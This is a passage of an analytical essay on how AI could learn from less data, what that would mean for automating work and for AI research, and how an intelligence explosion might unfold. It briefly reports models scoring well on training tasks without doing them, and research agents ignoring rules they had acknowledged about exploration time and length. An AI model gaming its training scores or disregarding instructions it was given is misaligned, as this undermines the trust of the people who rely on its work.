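Developers have a growing reason to use text more efficiently because, according to Kim and colleagues, the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation companies use for pretraining grows fourfold each year.

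The simplest way to train a model with less text is to repeat the text. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four epochs, or complete passes through the same text, reduce a model's error almost as much as an equal amount of new text would. With many more passes, the model overfits. Kim and colleagues found that stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, delays overfitting. When they set the decay to 16 times its usual strength, a model with 300 million parameters did best with 16 passes.

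Averaging separately trained models saved more data, perhaps because each model picks up somewhat different patterns. The researchers estimated that three averaged models of this size did better than a single infinitely large model would. Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, so they trained one model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the group's improvement.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, made memorising harder in a different way. Their models read each passage twice, once normally and once with randomly chosen words hidden, and had to predict the next word both times. A model that has memorised a passage by its odd details will fail when those details are hidden, so it has to rely on more general patterns. The method improved models of every size tested, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and Xu and colleagues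 estimate that it helped as much as training on about 1.3 times as much text.

Xu and colleagues also corrected an earlier claim that diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, learn much better from little text than standard models do. Diffusion models had reached an error of 3.60, and standard models 3.88. When Xu and colleagues gave both designs much stronger weight decay, the diffusion model improved to 3.48 and the standard model to 3.42. The two kinds of error aren't exactly comparable, so the standard model may not be better, but the apparent advantage of diffusion had come mostly from poor settings for the standard model. Other claims of data efficiency may have the same flaw, since developers have spent years tuning standard models to save computation, not data.

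Training on meaningless patterns can also help a model learn language. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on neural cellular automata before it saw any text. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which one rule sets each cell's next state from the states of its neighbours. Each training sequence used a new random rule, and the researchers removed sequences that were too regular or too chaotic. To predict the next step, the model had to infer the rule from the earlier steps, much as a language model has to infer what a document is about. After about 160 million tokens of this training, the model learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from scratch. If each piece of text is used only once, the model therefore needs 29% to 38% less text to reach the same performance. This is a clear case of positive transfer from a task without words, and it helped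 more than initial training on ten times as many tokens of web text. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate one token to another.

A model can also write more text for itself. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, Yang and colleagues (2025) used three steps:

1. They searched a collection of text for pairs of documents on similar subjects.
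2. They trained a model to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
3. They had that model write new documents based on the whole collection, and mixed these into the pretraining text.

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it misses much of what related documents have in common. The second step teaches the model to find a shared idea and express it differently. On question-answering tests, models trained this way gained up to about 60% as much as they would have from 20 times as much unique text. If scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of text, that gain is equivalent to having about 6 times as much text ($20^{0.6}$).

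Yang and colleagues trained their document-writing model only on the collection itself. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) instead uses a separate model to write the documents, and combines them with repetition, stronger regularisation and averaging. These documents draw on what that model learned from its own training text, so a fair count of the data would include that text too.

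Even combined, these gains are small beside the gap between models and people. If Kim and colleagues' roughly fivefold saving could be multiplied by the savings of 1.3 times from hidden words, 1.6 times from cellular automata and 6 times from synthetic documents, which nobody has shown, the total would be about 65 times. Leading models learn from at least 50,000 times as much text as people do.

### Learning inside a world model

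The largest savings in experience have come in games, from agents that practise inside a world model. Dreamer is the best-known series of such agents. Its third version, from 2023, was the first to find diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations. Finding them requires thousands of decisions in a row with very little feedback.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap went further with Dreamer 4 in 2025. They trained a world model on 2,500 hours of recorded play, including the players' mouse movements and key presses, until it could predict the picture on the screen after any action. The agent then practised by RL entirely inside this model. It chose an action, the world model generated what would happen next, and the agent received a reward when it succeeded. It found diamonds in the real game without having practised there, and did much better than earlier agents that had used 100 times as much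 data. The world model also learned most of what it needed to know about the effects of actions even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' controls.

That last result may matter more than the diamonds, because video of people working is plentiful but recordings of exactly what they did with their hands or mouse are rare. If Dreamer 4's result held outside Minecraft, companies would need far fewer of the detailed recordings that Davidson expects them to collect. But 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time work, and Minecraft's rules are much simpler than those of a workplace.

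EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses its world model to plan as well as to learn. Before each move, it picks a few possible actions and imagines their consequences, then drops the worse half and looks further ahead with the rest. It also returns to old experiences with its improved model and draws new lessons from them. Wang and colleagues tested it on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play on each. They scored each game as

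$$\frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random play}}{\text{human score} - \text{random play}}$$

so that 1 means human level. The average was 2.43 and the median 1.29, but the agent beat the human score on only 15 of the 26 games. A few enormous wins raise the average. Demon Attack alone adds more than 0.4 to it.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
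| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

People still beat every deep RL agent in Wang and colleagues' comparison on nine of the games. In Private Eye, Seaquest and Frostbite, rewards come only after long sequences of correct actions. Alien, Amidar, Ms. Pac-Man and Hero require systematic exploration of large mazes, and Freeway requires waiting for the right moment to cross a road. The ninth is BattleZone. The agent does best at fast games that score almost every action. Simulating future play doesn't help an agent that has never received a reward, whereas a person who sees a detective and a street already guesses that the detective should look for clues. Agent57, an earlier agent with strong rewards for curiosity, beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the full Atari set, but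 it needed far more than two hours of play.

Most paid work is more like Private Eye than Demon Attack because feedback comes late. Language models could provide the background knowledge that these agents lack. Qwen-AgentWorld, which trained a language model to predict how software responds, is an early attempt to combine the two approaches.

Byrnes objects to counting only an agent's real experience when comparing it with a person. If AlphaZero had needed just 100 real games to learn the rules of chess and had simulated the other 40 million, he would still consider the 40 million important. People also rehearse in their heads, but they mostly stop taking in the world around them while they do, so rehearsal uses up part of a lifetime. He accepts that such methods are valuable to a developer who has plenty of computation and little data, which is the situation that matters for timelines.

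### Whether saving data costs computation

Nearly all these methods use more computation on each example. Eight models that each read a text 16 times use 128 times as much computation as one model of the same size that reads it once, and Kim and colleagues' full recipe reduces the data needed only about fivefold. Xu and colleagues' models process everything twice, and agents with world models use most of their computation on imagined experience. The cellular automata are an exception, because a short period of practice reduced the amount of both text and computation needed. One of Byrnes's critics expects such exceptions to become rarer as researchers use up the easy improvements, and thinks training an AGI would take at least a thousand times more computation than the best gaming graphics card could supply.

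Byrnes instead expects a new kind of algorithm that needs little data and little computation. Existing methods are poor evidence against him because their designers chose to use computation freely. Xu and colleagues' method, for example, saves data but not computation, which is what they explicitly set out to do. The arithmetic also does not rule out saving both. A model with 150 trillion parameters, one for each synapse in the brain, that read a person's 200 million words once would use about $6 \times (1.5 \times 10^{14}) \times (2 \times 10^{8})$, or $1.8 \times 10^{23}$, operations. That is less than a thousandth of the $10^{27}$ that Greenblatt expected leading training runs to use soon. Gwern's untested proposal to train enormous models on little text would aim for savings of this kind.

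Even so, such a model would be far too large for a single gaming card. At one byte per parameter, it would take up 150 terabytes, thousands of times the card's memory. A card that performs $10^{14}$ operations a second would also need almost a century to perform the $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations that Greenblatt attributes to a human lifetime of learning. Byrnes's forecast of training on a single card therefore requires both a much smaller network and a much lower estimate of how much computation the brain does. He thinks, on neuroscientific grounds, that the brain does less computation, but no working system yet supports this view.

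If learning from less data takes more computation, the companies with the largest data centres would build a human-like learner first, and a hospital with few records would probably have to rent their systems. Governments could also track training by monitoring large collections of chips. If one algorithm reduced the need for both data and computation, small groups could train powerful systems without governments noticing. Ordinary progress already makes monitoring harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that computation gets about 1.3 times cheaper each year and algorithms about 3 times more efficient. At those rates, the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability falls about 900-fold in five years. The paper concludes that monitoring would have to cover ever more computing hardware. An algorithm of the kind Byrnes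 expects could reduce training costs by that much almost at once.

### Start-ups betting on new methods

Investors are funding attempts to build AI that learns from less data. Flapping Airplanes, which has no product, is a San Francisco company founded in late 2025 by Aidan Smith and the brothers Ben and Asher Spector. It raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion in October at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its January value, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*. The company estimated that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. It wanted to try new training objectives and perhaps replace gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's parameters.

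The work the company has described since then is mostly about chips. Smith says it has been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's graphics processors. UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation* describes this as a "megakernel", which combines jobs that would otherwise run separately so that the chip spends less time idle. Ben Spector had worked on the idea at Stanford. In *How Many Llamas Can Dance in the Span of a Kernel?*, Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025) report that running an entire small language model as a single program was about 50% faster than using the best existing software. This speeds up computation but doesn't help a model learn more from an example. Coverage of the October round describes no experiment in which the company's models learned from less data.

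Asher Spector has said that a model a million times more data-efficient would be about a million times easier to deploy in the economy, but that would be true only if data were the sole obstacle. A firm would still have to give the model access to its systems, check its work and decide who is responsible for its mistakes, and greater data efficiency wouldn't make those tasks a million times easier.

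Core Automation has a more modest target. Its founder, Jerry Tworek, wants models that learn continuously and need 100 times less data. With that reduction, a model that now trains on 40 trillion tokens would still need 2,000 times as many words as a person encounters by adulthood. Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026 because he thought fundamental research was no longer possible there. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that the company also plans to automate its own research, so it is pursuing an efficient learner by Davidson's route. Sacra's *Core Automation* puts the company's first round at $100 million and its valuation then at $1 billion. Axios (2026) reported in August that it was seeking up to $500 million more. The company has made public only aims for its methods, such as learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and RL, and no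 measurements of how much data they save.

These valuations are weak evidence of when such a method will arrive. A 1% chance of building a company worth $600 billion would justify paying $6 billion for Flapping Airplanes. Part of that price may also be for software that gets more out of Nvidia's chips.

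## How a jump in transfer would change the automation of work

If AI could learn new tasks from far less data, firms could afford to automate tasks that are now too rare to be worth teaching to an AI. How many tasks this would add depends on how much it costs to teach an AI a task and how much of that cost is for data.

### When a task is worth teaching

Suppose workers earn $W$ a year in total for doing a certain task. Teaching an AI the task costs $C$ once, and running the AI costs a fraction $r$ of the wages it replaces. If the investment has to pay for itself within $T$ years, automation is worthwhile when

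$$W > \frac{C}{T(1-r)}$$

Suppose teaching an AI system a job costs $10 million, running it costs 20% of the wages it replaces, and the employer wants to recover the teaching cost within two years. Automating the job is then worthwhile only if its yearly wage bill exceeds $6.25 million, which is 100 workers at $62,500 each. If teaching becomes a hundred times cheaper, the threshold falls to $62,500, or about one worker's wages.

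But teaching also takes computation, engineers to connect the AI to a firm's systems, and staff to test it. If data make up a fraction $d$ of the teaching cost and the AI needs $g$ times less data, the cost falls to $C(1-d+d/g)$. The table shows the new cost in the $10 million example when the AI needs 100 times less data.

| Share of teaching cost that is data | New teaching cost | Yearly wages needed |
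|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100,000 | $62,500 |
| 90% | $1.09 million | $681,000 |
| 50% | $5.05 million | $3.16 million |
| 10% | $9.01 million | $5.63 million |

When data are half the cost, even an AI that needed no data at all would only halve the threshold.

A better learner might also be expensive to run. According to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026), Flapping Airplanes co-founder Aidan Smith suspects that data-efficient models may cost at least as much to run as current ones and could be larger, as the human brain is. If running costs rose from 20% to 80% of wages, the threshold would quadruple. Above 100%, automation would lose money even if teaching were free. High running costs may be temporary, since Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability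 falls rapidly.

### The price of expert data

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or buy RL environments. A practice task with an automatic grader usually costs $200 to $2,000. An imitation website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. They cite an estimate from Mechanize that the computation for training on one task costs about $2,400.

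These prices give a rough idea of how much of the teaching cost is data. Suppose a skill takes 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each, all in one $300,000 environment. The tasks cost $1 million and the computation $2.4 million, so the total with the environment is $3.7 million. A method that needed only ten tasks, with the same computation on each, would cut the total by 91%, to $334,000. But most existing ways to save data use more computation on each example. If the ten tasks required as much computation as the original thousand, the total would fall by only 27%, to $2.71 million.

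The market for this material is large. Futurum Group's *Mercor's Acquisition of Deeptune* (2026) puts Scale AI's revenue at $1.13 billion and its market share at 7.6%, which implies about $15 billion for all AI data services, a broader category than expert data. Sacra reports that Mercor, which supplies experts to AI companies, has paid its contractors more than $2 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. That would pay roughly 3,000 people for a full day's work.

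Patel takes spending on this scale as a sign of how badly models learn. It is still small compared with what AI companies spend on computation. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in a year, while OpenAI's computing budget for research and development in 2026 was about $19 billion, according to Barber and Denain. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites, but at $20,000 each, a hundred cost only $2 million. The price of data therefore probably does not hold these companies back on common tasks.

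Task quality is a bigger problem. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work, and that models often find ways to score well without doing the task. If a model needed ten training tasks instead of a thousand, checking them would be much easier, but a single bad task would do more damage.

Teaching can also get cheaper without any improvement in transfer. *The Training Grounds* (2026) cites a system in which language models write new environments for about $4 each. Such environments may be too simple or too faulty to replace expensive ones. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many imitation websites are so buggy they are useless. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicts that AI companies will soon pay much more per task for better ones. Mechanize sells such tasks, but its argument is reasonable.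 Buying a $200 task instead of a $2,000 one saves $1,800, which is less than the $2,400 of computation wasted on a useless task.

### Rare and firm-specific tasks

The most detailed evidence on how teaching costs limit automation comes from computer vision. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) estimates when automating 420 visual tasks in American jobs, such as inspecting luggage, would save money. It takes its list of tasks and many of its costs from *Beyond AI exposure* (Svanberg and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to identify which of the tasks AI can do are worth paying it to do.

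Li and colleagues fine-tuned image models in 80 settings to measure how performance depends on the amount of data, the length of training and model size. They also asked 3,778 people familiar with the occupations studied how often workers make mistakes, and used the answers to set the accuracy an AI would need. In their model, a firm can automate a task completely, or use a less accurate AI that narrows down the possibilities and have a worker choose among those that remain.

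If every firm has to build its own system, automation saves money on only 10.8% of these tasks, weighted by wages. The figure rises to 96.7% if all the firms in an industry group share one system, and to 99.6% if the whole economy shares one, because sharing spreads the fixed cost of development over more workers.

Sharing a system assumes that it works equally well at every firm. Real firms have different cameras, lighting and products, just as the laboratory of Patel's biologist prepares slides in its own way. The first estimate therefore applies if nothing transfers between firms, and the second if transfer within an industry is perfect. Better transfer between firms could add at most about 86 percentage points, the gap between the two estimates. But visual tasks are a small part of the economy, and even the highest estimate comes to less than 4% of all American pay.

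Needing fewer images would help much less than needing no new system. By the fitted formula, a small model can replace 80% of the labour in a simple choice between two categories, such as whether a part is defective, and about 76% with a hundredth as many images. With 500 categories, 1% more data raises the share of labour replaced by about 0.02%, while 1% more training raises it by about 0.5%. Image models already learn simple tasks from little data, so most of the saving would have to come from spending less on the engineers, experts and computation that each new system requires.

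Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run choice, because accuracy gets more expensive as it approaches perfection. Their results support this mainly for firms that build systems alone, where partial automation accounts for 8.4 of the 10.8 points. With one system for the whole economy, complete automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 points. Some difficult tasks are exceptions, such as two visual tasks that take up 13% of zoologists' time and involve telling apart about 250 kinds of plant or animal. Even a system shared by an industry group would be worth using for less than half of that work.

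The threshold formula also gives a rough estimate for Patel's biologist. Suppose she earns $100,000 a year and spends a twentieth of her time deciding which dots are macrophages. With running costs of 20% and a two-year payback period, teaching an AI the task is worth at most $8,000. That would buy two RL practice tasks, including computation, or about 94 hours of an expert's time at Mercor's average rate. But if she could show a general model a few dozen slides and correct its mistakes, teaching it might take two hours of her time, worth about $100. The model would need good marginal sample efficiency and would have to remember her corrections the next day.

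### Jobs made of new problems

When a problem comes up only once, a firm can't spread the cost of teaching an AI to solve it over later uses. The AI has to learn while it works, and its computation must cost less than a person's time. At $85 an hour, a person's work on a two-day problem costs $1,360. GPT-6 Astra cost about $340 per ARC-AGI-3 game, but nobody has shown that it could learn to solve a typical two-day problem for that amount.

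RL depends on occasional successes, so it helps little with problems that a model can't yet solve at all. The people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a model to succeed on at least 2% or 3% of its attempts at a task, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, before training on it. Expert demonstrations can replace the missing successes only if somebody has already solved a similar problem. A better learner would make it possible to automate some of this work for the first time, as well as making automation cheaper.

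Tests of professional work mostly measure how well a model does a task rather than how quickly it learns a new one. OpenAI's GDPval contains over a thousand tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a tax return or making slides for a client. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of comparisons in which the experts judge the model's work to be as good or better. In January 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that the highest score was about 71%, for GPT-5.2, and leading models have improved since.

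That is strong evidence that models can do common professional tasks. But each task comes with written instructions and the necessary documents, so somebody has already worked out what the client needs and found the relevant material. SemiAnalysis also says the tasks lean towards unusually specific digital work. The test leaves out work in which an employee has to discover what the problem is, or learn over several months what a client dislikes.

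AI had not replaced radiologists when SemiAnalysis wrote, because their work involves more than reading scans. Many people had predicted that it would after image recognition improved. By contrast, the Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives bank tellers and travel agents as examples of jobs so predictable that older technology automated them. SemiAnalysis expects AI to replace people in short, repetitive work such as call centres, and mostly to assist them in consulting and software engineering. If that is right, better transfer would matter most in consulting and software engineering, because AI could replace call-centre workers without it.

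### Physical work

People quickly learn to do useful work with existing robots by remote control, so Patel argues that robots' slow learning, rather than their hardware, holds robotics back. Developers have to send robots into a thousand different homes to learn to pick up dishes or fold laundry. A robot that learned as quickly as a person would need only a few demonstrations in each home.

Demonstrations are expensive to collect, so needing fewer of them could save a lot of money. If a million hours of demonstrations cost $20 an hour, a hundredfold reduction would cut the bill from $20 million to $200,000. But the robot itself would cost as much as before. If it costs $30,000 and lasts three years, that is $10,000 a year, so a household that pays $3,000 a year for cleaning would lose money on it even if it arrived fully trained, while a hotel might not because it could keep the robot busy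 all day.

Automating physical work also depends on many things besides the robot. In Sequoia Capital's *Inside Zipline’s Autonomous System*, executives of the drone-delivery company Zipline say that the drone is only 15% of the solution. The rest includes managing stock, fitting in with other air traffic and building backup systems. Better AI could help with parts of this, such as managing stock, but learning from fewer demonstrations wouldn't have changed the law in the United States, where drone delivery was illegal when Zipline began delivering blood in Rwanda in 2016.

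### Whether deployment would become a million times easier

We can use the formula for teaching costs to test Asher Spector's claim about a model a million times more data-efficient, if "easier" to deploy means cheaper. Even an AI that needed no data would make a $10 million project a million times cheaper only if everything except data cost $10. In the earlier example, the tasks and environment made up about a third of the cost, so removing both without reducing computation would make teaching only about 1.5 times cheaper.

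Spector's claim makes more sense for work that AI can't currently do because there is too little data. TBPN Digest says the company hopes to make customised models possible in industries with few records of their own. A better learner could make impossible projects practical in those industries, a change that can't be expressed as a single multiple. Firms would still have to let the AI learn from the records they do have.

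Other obstacles would remain. Futurum Group's *Mercor Bets on Real-World AI Training* reports that 55.4% of business decision-makers name the reliability of AI agents, including their tendency to make things up, as a top challenge. Better transfer would help somewhat, because a model that generalised better would probably make fewer mistakes on unfamiliar cases. It would not give agents access to sites that block them, however quickly they could learn to use them. Amazon blocks most AI agents from its site because, according to SemiAnalysis, shopping agents let customers avoid its advertisements.

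McKinsey found in August 2026 that 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on their earnings, the same share as a year earlier, although leading models had improved a great deal in that time. Firms may be slow to reorganise, in which case a better learner would also take years to affect most of them. Or models may have improved at common tasks but not at learning what is particular to each firm, as Patel would expect. The survey result is consistent with both explanations. It also doesn't show how much each firm gains, so a company whose savings rose from $1 million to $50 million would leave the percentage unchanged.

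A more informative comparison would follow firms in the same industry as they adopted an AI that could learn on the job. If slow learning is the main obstacle, firms that had gained nothing from earlier models should start to benefit within months. If they still gained nothing, the obstacle would more likely be management, regulation or access.

### The tasks left over

Economists have long argued that when some tasks become much more productive, the slowest remaining tasks limit growth. William Baumol made this argument in the 1960s about services such as live music, where a string quartet still takes four players as long to perform as it did in Beethoven's time. As other goods get cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to whatever still needs people.

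A simple version shows how strong the limit can be. Suppose AI does a fraction $f$ of all work at no cost, everyone moves to the remaining work, and every product needs both kinds in fixed proportions. Output can then grow at most to

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times its original level. Automating half of all work at most doubles output, while automating 90% raises it at most tenfold. Automating every visual task in Li and colleagues' study, which together account for less than 4% of pay, would raise output by only about 4%.

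The formula also implies that rare tasks matter more than you would expect from the wages paid for them. Suppose current methods can eventually automate 90% of work, and a better learner can automate another 9%, made up of rare, firm-specific and unfamiliar tasks. Automating that 9% raises the limit on output from 10 times the original level to 100 times. Patel points to a related effect that economists call O-ring dynamics, in which one bad step can ruin the value of all the others. An AI that does nineteen steps well and the twentieth badly may be worth little until it learns the twentieth.

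Better transfer can raise the limit only if people still do the remaining work because AI hasn't learned to do it. If the last 10% of work consists of jobs that the law reserves for people, or that customers want a person to do, output can't grow more than tenfold, however quickly AI learns.

The limit is less strict in practice, because firms can redesign their work to need less of whatever is scarce. A lawyer who has to approve every contract could check only the unusual clauses. People can also buy more of what AI makes cheap and less of what still needs human labour. But the formula assumes that workers can move at once to the tasks that remain. A software engineer who loses her job may need years of training to become a nurse, and output would stay below the limit in the meantime.

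## How a jump in transfer would change the speed of AI research

AI research also involves many tasks, so the ones AI can't do limit how much it speeds up the research. If poor transfer is what keeps AI from doing them, a better learner could make research much faster. It would help less if researchers are mostly waiting for computing power to run their experiments.

### The parts of research that lack data

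Code is plentiful, but there are far fewer records of research taste. Published papers describe the experiments researchers chose, but seldom the ones they considered and dropped, or why they gave up on an idea.

Feedback on taste is also slow and expensive. To find out whether a new network design still helps at full scale, a company has to train a very large model with it. Current RL would require something like thousands of these runs for an AI to practise the decision, and no company can afford that many. A more sample-efficient AI could learn from the few large runs the company does anyway, as its human researchers do.

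Davidson thinks companies can make up for some of the missing data. Forethought suggests that when AI does badly at some part of research, the AI could think for a long time to write good demonstrations, or the company could build tests and RL environments around that weakness. AI's research judgement may already be improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which the company's model Claude Mythos Preview beat people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But being good at single decisions doesn't guarantee good judgement over a whole project, where one bad early choice can waste weeks.

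### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic based the figure on ratings by its own models. Despite this increase, the company had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

These findings are compatible. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go $1/(1-0.26)$, or 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. Claude also helps people with the other 74%, which should speed up research further, but people have to check its output. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic by June.

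OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, also in September, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention.

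Other measures show larger gains but are less informative about research as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and another in which Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 4. Anthropic's engineers also added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But people may misjudge their own productivity, and adding more code doesn't necessarily make a program better.

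### Agents with an unpublished research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to review its work as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the papers' findings because they weren't on the web.

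The first question was whether adjusting a language model's parameters can control its personality traits. The second was how to build an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new data made the model less accurate, but not when the data changed in ways that didn't hurt accuracy. The agent had six days for each project, $3,000 to spend on running Claude, and access to the web and GPUs for experiments.

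The agents did the engineering well. They repaired broken servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. People had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In the TabPFN project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

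The agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to the authors' early approaches, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak experiments. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had 110 hours left. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

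### Whether the agents failed because they generalise badly

Some of this looks like weak generalisation. Models mostly practise on tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score, which does little to train them to question the goal or start again. In an earlier experiment by the same team, a similar agent built and released an iPhone app by itself, so its engineering skills carried over to a new project. Kirgis and colleagues also think agents misjudge time because they learned about time from human writing. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but it doesn't seem to account for this.

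Other failures had more to do with memory. The agents ignored rules about how long to explore and how many pages to write, even though they had acknowledged some of them at the start. Kirgis and colleagues blame the way agents condense their history during a long project. The software bug also forced the TabPFN agent to restart 14 times and the other agent five times, and the agents lost some of what they knew each time. The test may also have encouraged bad papers, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure.

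A second attempt at the TabPFN question makes it less likely that the bug was to blame. Kirgis and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents, and again got weak experiments and no new contribution. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. It did find real data to test its method on, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial examples.

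The most informative result came from letting each agent send its draft to another AI that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors made later. The agents had therefore been told what was wrong with their papers, but they responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. They failed to think of a better experiment or to go back and look for one.

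If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts as rewards in RL. Models could then practise running projects, so developers wouldn't have to wait for that skill to transfer from other training. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so the reviewers may reject everything. Giving the reviewers the human authors' own papers would be an easy way to check.

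Two projects are a small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or got stuck on their first conclusion. They didn't test human researchers who were new to the questions and had only six days, so it is unclear how well a person would have done. The original authors had spent months on their papers. Companies have also released stronger models since, including GPT-6 Astra. The experiment is good evidence that an agent skilled at engineering isn't automatically good at running a project, but much weaker evidence that a new learning algorithm would solve the problem.

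### Inventions that nobody has explained

Forethought expects two data problems to slow AI down even if it matches human researchers. Models learn how transformers work from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs, as well as from the original paper. When AI invents a replacement, no such material about it will exist, so AI may understand its own invention less well than it understood the transformer. Davidson calls this first problem the "paradigm tax". AI could match human researchers, make a big discovery, and then fall behind them again because it doesn't understand the discovery well enough to build on it.

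The obvious remedy is to have AI write up the invention and train the next model on the result. A few papers might be enough for a human specialist, but a model that learns slowly would need a large and varied collection of examples. AI would have to write these, and models often learn less from text written by AI than from text written by people. The company could avoid this work by sticking to familiar methods, but it would then lose any benefits of the new ones.

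Data also get harder to improve once they are better than the work of human experts. Filtering text and paying specialists can only bring data up to the level of the best human work. To go further, AI has to produce examples better than any it has seen. For instance, it could work on a problem for a very long time and then train the next model to reach the same answer quickly, though this uses a lot of computation. But setting and checking a hard problem is often easier than solving it, so Davidson expects data quality to keep improving, though more slowly.

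He would be surprised if the two problems together made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. He doesn't expect them to stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same amount. In Forethought's example, AI would otherwise take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If each step takes 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes a month and a half, which is still much quicker.

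Davidson would be wrong if the handicap grew enough. It could grow because later inventions will build on earlier ones, so AI may have to teach itself an ever longer chain of ideas that no person has explained. In his example, the second step would take as long as the first only if the handicap quadrupled between them. That margin is large only because the example assumes very strong acceleration.

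### When each improvement comes faster than the last

Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Researchers measure this with a returns parameter, $r$, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. If $r$ is constant, each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the last one. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research it gets done each month. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

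$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

To estimate $r$, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI finding that the computation needed to run image-recognition systems at a fixed standard halved about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017. If, for illustration, research effort had doubled every 18 months over the same period, $r$ would be 18/15, or 1.2. Eth and Davidson conclude from evidence on several kinds of software that $r$ is probably above 1.

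That estimate comes from a period when companies were also using far more computation to train their models. Some improvements work only in large training runs, and Forethought says progress might be half as fast if training computation stopped growing. In that case $r$ would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. The table shows the effect, assuming the first doubling takes three months in both cases.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Time if $r = 1.2$ | Time if $r = 0.6$ |
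|---|---|---|
| First | 3 months | 3 months |
| Second | 2.7 months | 4.8 months |
| Fifth | 1.9 months | 19 months |
| Tenth | 1.1 months | 16 years |
| All ten together | 19 months | 43 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. They take less than two years at a value of 1.2 and most of a researcher's career at 0.6. Davidson accepts that the lower value could "very plausibly" block a software intelligence explosion, but he attributes the obstacle to a shortage of computation, not of data.

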